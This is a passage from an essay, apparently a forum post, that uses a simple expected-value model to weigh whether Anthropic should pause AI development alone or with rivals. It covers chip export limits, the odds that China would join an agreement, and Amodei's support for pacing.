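RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argues similarly that Anthropic should not stop alone. Suppose things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops the technology quickly, but only 60% if another company does. With *L* at 200, the extra 20 percentage points of risk make *S* 40, so Anthropic should drop out only if the chance that everyone else stops too is above 93%. But another company might win even if Anthropic stayed in the race. If dropping out raised the chance of that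 by 25 points, *S* would be 10 and the threshold 77%. The argument also depends on Anthropic being the safer developer, and every company has a reason to believe that about itself.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's plan to reduce *S* by restricting chip exports to China, protecting models from theft and stopping unauthorised copying of their abilities. These measures could also reduce *r*, because Chinese leaders who think the United States wants to keep them behind have less reason to join an agreement. If the measures cut *S* from 3 to 1 but also cut *r* from 40% to 20%, *V* would rise from −0.6 to −0.2, which is still too low to justify a five-year pause.

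Amodei can oppose that pause and support pacing without contradicting himself. Suppose pacing delays dangerous AI by one year and reduces the risk from 10% to 8.5%. *G* is then 2. If the United States keeps most of its lead, *S* might be only 0.2, so pacing is worth trying when *r* is above 9%. For a five-year pause with *S* at 9, he would need to be 75% sure that it would hold.

That explains Amodei's position only if the danger from rivals is his main objection. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. In such a pause *r* is 1, so *S* no longer matters, and the answer depends only on whether the fall in risk is worth giving up the benefits. If Amodei would not support even that pause, his disagreement with those who want a longer stop is about *pd*, *L* or *B*, and an agreement with China would not resolve it.
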